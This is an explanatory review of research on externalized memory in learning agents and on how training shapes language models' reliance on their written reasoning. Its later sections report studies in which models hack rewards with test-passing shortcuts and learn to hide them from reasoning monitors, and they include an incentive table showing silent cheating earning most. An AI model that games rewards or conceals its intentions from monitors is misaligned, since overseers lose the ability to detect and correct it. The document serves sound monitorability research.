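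Earlier researchers gave such learners an explicit store and actions for changing it. In 1999, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, trained a simulated cart to shuttle between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart could not sense whether it was carrying a load, but it could set or clear one external bit, and in most runs it learned to use the bit to make the trip in the fewest possible steps. Peshkin and colleagues credit Littman and Martín with earlier versions of the idea. Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, let simulated robots write numbers instead of bits, though they class this memory as internal. The robots needed a separate teaching program to work out which numbers to store. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, attribute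 part of the difficulty to letting agents write anything. In one of their tasks, an agent must press a button to turn off a force that pulls it down, and then reach a cookie. If it records that the force is off before pressing the button, it acts as if the force were already off. Agents learned better when they could only choose whether to save what they had just observed, because they could no longer record events that had not happened.

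### A folded page

Martin and colleagues call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that a particular, different observation came earlier. Their example is a reader, Alice, who folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she returns. She only folds pages that she has already seen unfolded, so seeing a folded page guarantees that she saw an unfolded one before. The guarantee has to be complete, so a folded page would no longer be an artifact if a friend sometimes folded pages in a book that Alice had never opened.

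The Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns how much of the past one needs to keep in order to predict what comes next. If a history contains both an artifact and the earlier observation that it guarantees, one can drop the earlier observation and predict just as well. Let H be the full history, H′ the history without that observation, and O the next observation. Then

I(O; H) = I(O; H′)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof splits the information in the full history into two parts:

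I(O; H) = I(O; H′) + I(O; dropped observation | H′)

The last term is the information that the dropped observation adds to the rest of the history. It is zero because the rest includes the artifact, which determines what the dropped observation was. For example, if Alice's history is B, C, C, A, someone who knows her habits can infer the first entry from the last three. A history with several artifacts can lose one observation per artifact, as long as each artifact guarantees a different observation.

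The proof requires the artifact to show both that the earlier observation happened and when it happened. If Alice might have stopped reading an hour ago or a week ago, the folded corner does not show which, so dropping B could lose information. The theorem also concerns how many past observations a learner must remember, while the experiments measure how many adjustable weights it needs.

### A small learner against a larger one

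Martin and colleagues count memory as externalized if a learner would need more internal capacity to do equally well without artifacts. They compare two learners of the same design. One has capacity C and can see a trail. The other has a larger capacity, C′, and no trail. If P and P′ are the total rewards they earn, the smaller learner passes the test when

C < C′ and P ≥ P′

Martin (2026) explains the reasoning behind the test in a talk also called *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. Reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the learner or its surroundings. If a smaller learner does as well as a larger one, its surroundings must have supplied the difference.

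The learners moved up, down, left or right on a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint pattern of 8 × 8 pixels, about 10% of them black. When a learner reached the goal, which it could not see, it earned one point and was sent back to the start. It earned no points for anything else, including following a trail, so its total reward is the number of times it reached the goal.

The first kind of learner, linear Q-learning, scores each possible move by multiplying every pixel it sees by a weight and adding the results:

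value of a move = w₁ × pixel₁ + w₂ × pixel₂ + …

The first kind of agent usually made the move with the highest value. After each step it corrected its weights, much as the block-copying simulation corrected its time estimates. It had 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per move, one for each pixel in a square window around its position. The second kind, a deep Q-network, was a small neural network with two or three layers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 units. The researchers ran every version 30 times, each with different random starting weights.

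### Six kinds of marks

In the first experiment, the researchers drew a shortest path from the start to the goal. In the second, they tried four other kinds of fixed marks: a path eight steps longer than the shortest, a misleading path that headed for the goal and then veered off, a path traced by a random walk, and landmarks such as circles and triangles. In the third, the learner left a trail as it moved, and the trail gradually faded.

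*Average number of times the linear learner reached the goal*

| Marks on the grid | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
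| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| Learner's own trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

A learner with 16 weights that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no path. A linear learner needs at least 169 weights to give each of the 169 cells an independent value. When it can see a path, it can use a much simpler rule, such as going up on a vertical line and right on a horizontal one.

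This 16-weight learner externalized at least 48 weights per move, the difference between 64 and 16, because a 64-weight learner without a path fell far short of matching it. Martin and colleagues conclude instead that 48 is the maximum. The saving is probably no more than about 240 weights, since 256 were enough to reach the goal 6,842 times.

The neural network benefited much less from the path. With three layers of 16 units, it reached the goal 4,313 times with the shortest path visible and 3,658 times without a path. A network with twice as many units per layer reached it 4,179 times without a path.

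The linear learner passed the test with all four of the other fixed marks, but only at some sizes. With 16 weights, the random path and the landmarks made no clear difference. The neural network passed with every fixed mark except the misleading path. That path still raised the network's average score at all eight sizes, so even a trail that leads away from the goal may help somewhat.

The learner's own trail passed only at 256 weights. The researchers left the neural network out of this experiment because it trains on stored past experience and could not learn a good route while the trail kept changing.

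This last pass is weaker than it looks because, without any marks, the 400-weight learner did no better than the 256-weight one, so a small benefit was enough to pass. The 256-weight learner with its own trail made 7,599 visits to the goal, compared with 6,434 for the 400-weight learner without one. It made only 757 more visits than a learner of its own size without a trail, a difference that chance could explain. Learners with the random path or the landmarks also passed by beating the 400-weight learner.

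### A record or a signpost

A visible shortest path also serves as directions, and the test can't show whether it helps the learner as directions or as memory. Martin's argument assumes that reaching the goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, but a signpost reduces that amount. A driver who follows signs to the airport needs to know less about the city than one without signs, yet the signs don't record the driver's earlier trips. The researchers drew the fixed paths before the learner had moved, so these paths could not record anything it had done.

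The task doesn't require memory of earlier observations. The best move depends only on the learner's current cell, so a learner that can recognise every cell doesn't need to know how it got there. Martin and colleagues make clear that the memory they measure is knowledge stored in weights. Their experiments show that learners need less of this knowledge when useful marks are in view, but not that the marks serve as their memory.

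The smallest learner seems to have used the shortest path as a cue for which way to move. It reached the goal 6,467 times with that path but only 553 times with a path eight steps longer, which also led to the goal. If the grid has no inner walls, the longer path must include four steps in the wrong direction. The path's lines look the same whichever way the learner is going, so it has to make opposite moves at similar lines in different places. A learner that had only learned which move goes with which line would get stuck on the longer path.

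That learner also had little other information. Its 16 weights covered only the middle quarter of its own cell, and in roughly one cell in six that area would contain no black pixels. With 64 weights it could see the whole cell, and with 576 it could see the neighbouring cells too. Adding weights therefore improved its view, so some of the apparent memory saving may have come from the path making up for a limited view. At 576 weights, the shortest path raised the score by only 22%. The neural network had the full view at every size, which may be one reason it gained less.

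Martin and colleagues reply that the learners can't merely be following paths, since random paths and landmarks helped too. This is evidence that path-following isn't the whole explanation. But distinctive marks also make places easier to tell apart, and recognising a place is different from remembering a visit to it.

The grid without marks is also not quite the control that the theory requires, because its faint patterns are artifacts too. Every attempt began in the same cell and each cell had its own pattern, so a learner that recognises any other cell can be certain that it saw the starting cell earlier.

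The learner's own trail answers part of the objection, because it does record where the learner has been. At each step, the software added up to eight pixels to the trail and picked 300 pixels at random from the whole picture, each with a 25% chance of being cleared. If the picture covers just the grid, it has 104 × 104 = 10,816 pixels, so a mark lasts on average

10,816 ÷ (300 × 0.25) ≈ 144 steps

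That is long enough to carry information from one trip to the next. However, Martin notes that the trail becomes optimal over time. As the learner improves, it keeps redrawing its best route, and the record of past trips becomes directions for the next one. Martin also says that in a few cases this trail only approximately satisfies the definition of externalized memory.

### Trails that don't point to the goal

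In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (2012), Reid, Latty and colleagues studied slime mould, a brainless organism that leaves slime wherever it goes and avoids places that already have some. They put sugar behind a U-shaped barrier, so that moving straight towards the food led into a trap. On clean agar, 96% of the moulds reached the sugar within five days. When the researchers covered the agar with slime beforehand, which hid each mould's own trail, only 33% did. Without the barrier, the extra slime made no measurable difference. The trail marked only where the mould had already been, so it can't have given directions to the food.

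Agents can also learn to do the work of making marks. Chandrasekharan and Stewart (2004), in *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World*, simulated ten foragers that travelled between a home and a target. They could mark a spot as "home-like" or "target-like", but marking took a step in which they did not move, and they lost a point for every step. They learned to spend 58% of their time marking and still finished a trip in about 150 steps, compared with 300 for foragers that could not make marks. So they learned to spend time on marks when the marks saved more time than they took. However, the marks guided the foragers and all ten shared them, so each forager was partly using a record of what others had done.

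Both of these experiments, like Martin and colleagues' own, compare separate groups with and without usable marks. None of them altered the marks after a learner had come to use them. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, ran something close to this corruption test on simulated robots evolved through mutation and selection instead of trained by reinforcement learning. Two green signals in a corridor indicated which way to turn at two later junctions. The robot could no longer see the signals when it reached the junctions, so it had to keep the information somewhere.

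The robots used their position in the corridor to keep track of the signals. They moved towards one side or the other as they passed the signals, and their position then determined how they turned. The best robot with no internal memory reached the correct destination out of four 71.7% of the time.

Carvalho and Nolfi then moved robots to a position associated with a different destination. The robot without internal memory went to the wrong destination in 98% of cases, and so did one whose internal units could retain some information. A third robot, whose internal units were also connected to one another, recovered in 60% of cases. When the researchers held it in the wrong place for one second, it recovered in 20% of cases, and when they held it there for three seconds, it never recovered.

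## What agents learn when trained to reason before acting

The grid learners and robots learned to use marks in their surroundings because the marks made a task easier. A language-model agent that writes out its reasoning before each action can use its own text in the same way. But its prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing, may already contain enough information to choose the action. Training can therefore improve how the agent uses written reasoning to get from the prompt to an action, or how it chooses an action directly from the prompt, and a higher score doesn't show which improved.

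### Acting with and without reasoning

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes at successive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Their agents called software tools, ran elementary science experiments in a simulation, or did household chores described in text, such as putting a cool tomato in the microwave. Each household or science prompt contained the task, the latest actions and observations, and a list of available actions.

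Most of the agents were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 or 14 billion weights. In supervised training, they learned to imitate successful runs by GPT-5.4, including its reasoning. Separately, the researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning.

At each checkpoint, the researchers tested the agent with and without reasoning. To prevent reasoning, they began its reply with the marker that opens an action, so it had to act immediately. This amounts to repeating a withdrawal test throughout training.

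On examples held back from supervised training, the agents' actions matched GPT-5.4's more often as training went on, whether or not they reasoned first, and the two match rates rose in parallel. The agents also increasingly chose the same action with and without reasoning. On whole tasks, they did better when they reasoned first, but this advantage stayed roughly the same throughout training. Because one late mistake can spoil a good run, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 compare the two actions for the same situation. It preferred the reasoned action at a steady rate across checkpoints. People checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 93.

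An agent's reasoning can improve during training even if the accuracy it adds stays constant. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% without reasoning and from 50% to 90% with it, so the gap stays at 10 points. At first, reasoning reduces errors from 60 to 50 per 100 tasks, or by a sixth. By the end, it reduces them from 20 to 10, or by half. The result does show that much of the improvement was available without writing anything.

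### Reasoning borrowed from another situation

Liu and colleagues also ran a kind of corruption test, in which they replaced an agent's reasoning with all or part of a randomly chosen piece of reasoning that had led to a different action, then made the agent act immediately. Later checkpoints more often took the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. The trend appeared in all three settings, and the researchers report similar trends under reinforcement learning and for a Llama model.

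The corruption test showed that the agents became less reliant on their reasoning, while the withdrawal test showed a steady benefit from it. The two results are compatible, because an agent given reasoning from another situation may be told to open a fridge in a room that has none. A more competent agent should reject such advice, even if it still benefits from its own reasoning.

The agents also kept to the prompt more on unfamiliar tasks, which were harder for them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-weight agent scored 82 out of 100 on familiar household tasks and 44 on unfamiliar ones. One might expect this pattern from Jia and Mu's results, since their Gemma model followed more planted errors where it was less accurate.

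Liu and colleagues suggest that agents reason less well about unfamiliar tasks and therefore fall back on the prompt. Greater confidence in the direct action probably doesn't explain the result, since the agents were about as consistent in choosing one on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain it either, because the researchers supplied the reasoning in this test. The type of text may matter more. Jia and Mu changed one step in reasoning about the right problem, while Liu and colleagues gave agents reasoning about a different situation. In the tool-use setting, the unfamiliar tasks also had especially long prompts. Harder tasks can therefore come with either more or less reliance on written reasoning.

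### Where the training signal goes

The researchers' explanation for the stronger direct route starts with attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. In simplified form, one attention component computes

output = α₁ × v₁ + α₂ × v₂ + …

Here v₁ is the information taken from the first token, and α₁ is the weight that token receives. The weights add up to 1. If v₁ changes slightly, the output changes by α₁ times as much. Training works backwards through the same formula, so

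signal reaching a token's information = the token's weight × signal at the output

The argument then has three steps:

1. When the agent produces an action, nearly 80% of its attention goes to the prompt, partly because the prompt is much longer than the reasoning. More than half of the tokens that receive the most attention are also in the prompt.
2. When training corrects the action, the prompt therefore receives about four times as much of the signal along this path as the reasoning does.
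3. If the prompt already gives good clues to the action, these corrections strengthen the direct route and leave less for the reasoning to change.

A direct measurement gave similar proportions. Between 73% and 85% of the training signal from the action went to the prompt across the three settings and three sizes of Qwen3.

The researchers also trained models on mathematics, medical and science questions with short prompts, and the agreement between immediate and reasoned answers rose little, as the explanation predicts. But mathematics problems differ from household tasks in more than length. Few people could answer a mathematics problem without working it out, however long the prompt was. Adding irrelevant history to the same household tasks would be a better test of length.

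Attention also does not reliably show what determines an agent's action. An agent may decide through its reasoning to open the fridge, then attend to the prompt to copy the exact wording from the list of available actions.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with reinforcement learning and measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Checkpoints that were easier to monitor tended to attend more to the prompt, and their answers attended less to the reasoning. But in one model, Qwen3-4B, these checkpoints also tended to change their answers more when the researchers changed the conclusion of the reasoning. This is another reason for caution, because an answer can apparently depend strongly on text that receives little attention.

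### Training on the reasoning but not the action

If corrections to the action strengthen the direct route, leaving some of them out should weaken it. Liu and colleagues had the agent learn only from the reasoning in a randomly chosen 30% of the training examples, and from both the reasoning and the action in the rest.

*Scores after reinforcement learning, out of 100*

| Agent and setting | Familiar tasks, ordinary training | Familiar tasks, some actions left out | Unfamiliar tasks, ordinary training | Unfamiliar tasks, some actions left out |
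|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, household | 82 | 83 | 44 | 52 |
| 4 billion weights, science | 46 | 49 | 22 | 24 |
| 4 billion weights, tools | 69 | 71 | 61 | 64 |
| 8 billion weights, household | 95 | 95 | 86 | 89 |
| 8 billion weights, science | 57 | 61 | 40 | 44 |
| 8 billion weights, tools | 74 | 77 | 63 | 69 |

The average gain was about 2 points on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar ones. Each score averages only three training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. After supervised training with the same change, the advantage of reasoning generally grew in the household and science settings, but results for tools were mixed. It also stopped getting harder to overturn later checkpoints' choices with borrowed reasoning.

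These changes fit the explanation, but the amount left out made little difference. In supervised training, the 8-billion-weight agent scored 55 on household tasks when its training included every action. When 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the actions were left out, it scored 61, 63, 61 and 60 respectively. If the benefit came only from weakening the direct route, one might expect it to grow as more actions were left out, at least until the agent had too few to learn from. Leaving actions out may also help by making it harder to memorize the examples, which the agent saw five times each.

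Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, blocked the direct route more literally. They gave a small Gemma model arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. To see what controlled the answer, they changed the hint's value in the prompt or in the model's reasoning and measured how far each change shifted the answer:

balance = (effect of reasoning − effect of prompt) ÷ (effect of reasoning + effect of prompt)

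If changing the reasoning has three times the effect of changing the prompt, the balance is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. A negative balance means the prompt has more influence.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the balance became increasingly negative as the model learned to follow the hint, often without mentioning it. In an alternative method, the model still saw the whole prompt when it attempted a problem, but the researchers calculated the weight updates with the prompt hidden from the answer. The balance then stayed near or above zero. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from which route to the answer the updates could strengthen.

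### When training increases reliance

Reinforcement learning can also make a model rely more on its reasoning without blocking anything. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. They cut the model's reasoning short after each token and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is a reliance score, which is zero if the model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason.

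Reliance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained other copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where the written reasoning ended up neither influential nor informative, these copies did about 5 points better on average than the copies that reasoned. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned did 18 points better. The models seem to have kept using their reasoning mainly where it helped them earn the reward.

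Training before reinforcement learning can reverse the trend. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which reliance had been close to zero, such as rotating a grid of numbers, and first trained the model to imitate o3-mini's worked reasoning without the final answers.

*Approximate reliance after reinforcement learning on eight tasks*

| Worked examples beforehand | Reliance score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
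| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| 64 or 512 | 0.4 |

Reliance fell from about 0.1 to about 0.05 during reinforcement learning without worked examples, but rose during the same kind of training with them. With enough examples, final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. A useful way of reasoning apparently existed for these tasks, but the model did not find it on its own.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports a similar result in chess. Reinforcement learning led to unfaithful reasoning in a model that had first been trained only on the best move in each position. The model may have been justifying a move it had already chosen. Models first trained on sequences of several moves reasoned more faithfully.

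What the examples have to teach is less clear. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) gave a model with 1 billion weights eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics, it solved 69.3% of problems within two attempts, compared with 35.0% without any examples and 60.7% after training on thousands of correct solutions. The wrong sums could teach only the layout of an answer, so layout may also account for some of the benefit that Yu and colleagues found. Misra and colleagues did not test whether the answers depended on the reasoning.

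The pattern is different when models face a task they can't solve without writing out the steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps. The models wrote down the arrangement after every swap, and Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one. With four or more swaps, models that had to answer without writing did no better than chance.

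Xin compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. In the version with 1.7 billion weights, post-training raised the share of wrong arrangements that the model carried through to its answer from 38% to 85%. It also raised the share of runs in which the model tracked the letters correctly up to the altered step from 53% to 93%. Better tracking explains part of the increase in errors carried through, because a model that can't track letters can't carry an error forward correctly either. But when Xin counted only problems the model had tracked correctly up to that step, the share of wrong arrangements carried through still rose from 58% to 86%.

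In models with at least 4 billion weights, post-training changed this last measure by less than 3 percentage points. Those models already followed more than 90% of the errors before post-training, so the measure had little room to rise. Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the increase in the smaller model.

The household prompts list recent events and possible actions, which often makes the next action fairly obvious, and training can teach an agent to recognise it directly from the prompt. Models of this size can't work out the result of the twenty-four swaps in Xin's prompts that way, so they can improve only by writing the steps correctly and using them.

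### Reasoning about the wrong problem

An agent may have good reason to ignore what it writes if training has made its reasoning less informative. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose reasoning turned into a template during reinforcement learning. The wording still varied, but the content was much the same whatever the task. To detect this, the researchers calculated how likely a piece of reasoning was under each prompt in a batch. If the reasoning is a pure template, picking the prompt under which it is most likely identifies the prompt that produced it only about 1.6% of the time in a batch of, for example, 64.

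They trace the problem to tasks on which all of an agent's attempts earn similar rewards. Reinforcement learning compares these attempts, so similar rewards give it almost no basis for reinforcing one over another. Other parts of the training still push the agent to stay close to its original behaviour and keep its wording varied. These pressures are the same for every task, and they gradually erase the differences between the agent's responses to different tasks. Skipping tasks with little variation in reward made the reasoning more specific and improved the agents' performance.

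In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model to produce irrelevant reasoning. They used three kinds of problem: rearranging strings of zeros and ones, calculating dates, and finding the largest island on a grid. For each kind, they trained OLMo-3-7B-Think on 5,000 examples that paired a question with reasoning about one of the other kinds, followed by the correct answer. For instance, a question about islands came with reasoning about strings of zeros and ones. The trained model could write about an unrelated problem and still answer the original question correctly.

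Irrelevant reasoning normally harms performance. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) tested a model trained with relevant reasoning to find features in medical images. The share of features it located correctly fell from 82% to 69% when it was given reasoning from a different task, and fell less when it was given no reasoning. OLMo therefore probably learned to tolerate irrelevant text.

To measure that tolerance, the researchers swapped the model's reasoning for irrelevant text of the same length. If p is the probability of its answer after its own reasoning and q the probability after the swap, then

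dependence on content = (ln p − ln q) ÷ −(ln p + ln q)

The score is zero if the swap doesn't change the probability, and 2.20 ÷ 2.41 ≈ 0.91 if the swap lowers it from 90% to 10%. As training went on, scores fell well below those of a model trained on relevant reasoning.

This is weaker evidence of silent calculation than it seems. The model's own reasoning was already about the wrong problem, so the test replaced one irrelevant text with another, which made a low score almost certain. The measure also ignores whether the model's answer was right, so a model that always guessed the same number would score zero too.

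Accuracy is more informative, because the researchers had chosen problems on which another small model, Qwen3-4B, got at most 18% right without reasoning and at least 92% with it. If a model wrote only irrelevant text and its accuracy stayed near 92%, it would have to be solving the problems mostly in its activations, perhaps using the extra tokens as filler. But the researchers found it hard to keep accuracy high while training the model to reason this way. The model may have moved some of its reasoning into its activations and stopped doing some of it altogether.

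## Rewards and penalties on the written reasoning itself

Most of the training described so far rewarded a model for its answer or actions and let it write its reasoning freely. Developers can also penalise the length of the reasoning, because long reasoning is slow and expensive to produce, or reward or penalise its content, for example to discourage cheating.

### A charge per token

A simple objective with a charge for length is

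score = reward for the answer − charge × number of tokens

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and each token costs 0.0002 points. A model that has reached an answer could write another 200 tokens to check it, which would cost 0.04 points. On a hard question, the check might raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 75%. That is worth an average of 0.15 points, so the check pays for itself. On an easy question, it might raise the chance from 95% to 97%. That is worth only 0.02 points, so the model scores higher without it. A step is worth writing when

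gain in accuracy × reward for a right answer > charge × tokens in the step

The gain in accuracy from writing out a check depends on how well the model does without it. If the model learned to do most of the check in its activations, it might get the hard question right 73% of the time without the extra text. Writing the check would then add only 2 percentage points, too little to outweigh the length penalty. A length penalty could therefore lead the model to do more of the work in its activations, much as a delay led people copying patterns to memorize more of them.

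The first tokens of reasoning tend to help most. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B after different amounts of reasoning on 500 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, 70.8% with up to 2,048 and 76.6% with up to 8,192. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens added less than 6 points, though many runs finished before reaching the higher limit.

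### Shortening without losing accuracy

A fixed charge is hard to set. If it is too high, the model gives up right answers to save tokens, and in the extreme case it stops reasoning altogether. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, replace the charge with a rule that the model may shorten its text only while it stays about as accurate as it was originally. Each round of training has three steps:

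1. The model and a frozen copy of the original answer the same batch of problems.
2. If the model's accuracy is below the copy's by more than a set margin, the update favours right answers and ignores length.
3. Otherwise, the update favours shorter responses and ignores accuracy.

Once the text stops getting shorter, an optional second stage raises accuracy while keeping the text about as short as the first stage left it.

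The researchers trained two small models on mathematics problems and compared the method with two earlier ones, ThinkPrune and ACPO. The table covers only school mathematics problems on which responses had become shorter.

*Change in accuracy on problems with shorter responses*

| Method | Accuracy fell | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | 34.0% | 46.1% | 19.9% |
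| ACPO | 28.7% | 51.1% | 20.2% |
| Constraint-based training | 20.0% | 55.6% | 24.4% |

Each model tried every problem only 16 times, so its accuracy on a single problem would vary somewhat by chance even without training. The difference between the number of rises and falls is therefore more informative than either column alone. With ThinkPrune, accuracy fell on many more problems than it rose on, while constraint-based training produced slightly more rises than falls.

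### Why the text gets shorter

A model that writes less and stays accurate may have moved work into its activations, dropped redundant text, or stopped sooner once it had an answer. Wu and colleagues found that their method made the reasoning less repetitive as well as shorter, which suggests that some of the removed text was redundant. But a model that had moved work into its activations might also repeat itself less.

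Carlon and colleagues point out that comparing the accuracy and length of finished responses can't show whether the reasoning improved or only ended earlier. They therefore ran Qwen3-14B on each question with and without a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. They cut both runs at the same length and took the model's answer at that point, or its final answer if the run had already finished.

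The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%. At equal length, it changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 percentage points on graduate science questions and between −0.9 and +2.0 on the mixed set. Only the largest gain was clearly more than chance. Raising the announced limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased median length on the science questions only slightly, from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

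Another instruction, which asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, worked better under a tight limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, it raised accuracy on the mixed set from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from earlier stopping, since the share of runs that had already finished with a right answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But when neither run in a pair had finished, the instruction still added 2.7 points, which suggests that the reasoning itself had become slightly more useful. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1 point and could be due to chance.

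The researchers also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are trained with low, medium and high effort settings. Low- or medium-effort reasoning that finished gave answers 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. Most of the advantage at 512 tokens came from finishing earlier, and differences between unfinished runs were small and mixed.

Stopping sooner therefore explains much of the benefit in these experiments. But a prompt or an effort setting leaves the weights unchanged, so the results don't show what a model learns when training penalizes it for length. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model before and after such training.

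*What each explanation predicts after training with a charge for length*

| Explanation | Accuracy at equal length, both runs unfinished | Accuracy without reasoning | Old model given the new model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops sooner | Unchanged | Unchanged | No better than with its own text cut to that length |
| It drops redundant text | Higher | Unchanged | About as accurate as the new model |
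| It moves work inside | Higher | Higher | Less accurate than the new model |

The withdrawal test in the third column distinguishes dropped text from work the new model now does internally. The test should include a version with filler of the same length, because the model might do this work only while it has tokens to process. More than one explanation may be true, in which case the results would fall between the table's rows.

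### Penalising what the text says

Penalizing the content of a model's reasoning raises a different problem, because the model can avoid the penalty without changing what it does. Suppose a coding model can solve a task honestly 40% of the time. It can also write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and this kind of shortcut always earns the full point. A grader deducts 0.8 points if the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut.

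*Average score in an invented example*

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task honestly | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

With the penalty, taking the shortcut openly earns the least, but taking it silently still earns the most. That changes if the model needs to write about the shortcut to carry it out. If silent attempts worked only 30% of the time, they would earn an average of 0.3 points, less than honest work. Whether the penalty prevents cheating or hides it therefore depends on how much the cheating relies on the written reasoning.

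In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested penalising a model's written thoughts about cheating. The penalty could improve performance in the short run, but it didn't stop all the cheating and could teach the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

Google later applied this kind of pressure by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features associated with shortcuts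 became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop probably overstates the loss of openness. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions.

*Shortcuts implied by Google's figures*

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
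| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, mentioned shortcuts fell by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The model would still have disclosed most of its shortcuts, but in fewer words. This estimate is rough because it relies on features associated with shortcuts rather than a direct count.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to take shortcuts even when nobody grades its reasoning.

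### When only the answer earns a reward

Leaving the reasoning out of the grading doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which a penalty on the output can also change the reasoning. A model that learns to make its output look safe may carry the habit over to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

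Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing incentives. Breaking a rule pays when

extra reward from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty

If breaking the rule earns an extra 0.5 points on average and the penalty is 2 points, a monitor that catches 20% of violations reduces the average gain by only 0.4 points, so the model still gains 0.1 points by breaking the rule. Reasoning that justifies breaking the rule can lead to the rewarded action, and training may then reinforce that reasoning even though nobody grades it.

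Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens to a model's written reasoning when training rewards something other than the task in the prompt. They trained two copies of each of three models, one with the correct reward and one with a faulty reward. Both rewards depended only on the output.

*How often models did what the faulty reward paid for*

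| Task in the prompt | What the faulty reward paid for | Trained with the correct reward | Trained with the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two equally good responses | Favouring the one from Gemini over the one from Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write correct code | Passing some tests but failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

A monitor then read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. On average, it flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model had followed the faulty reward. A supervisor who could see the output would catch many more by counting the words in the answer.

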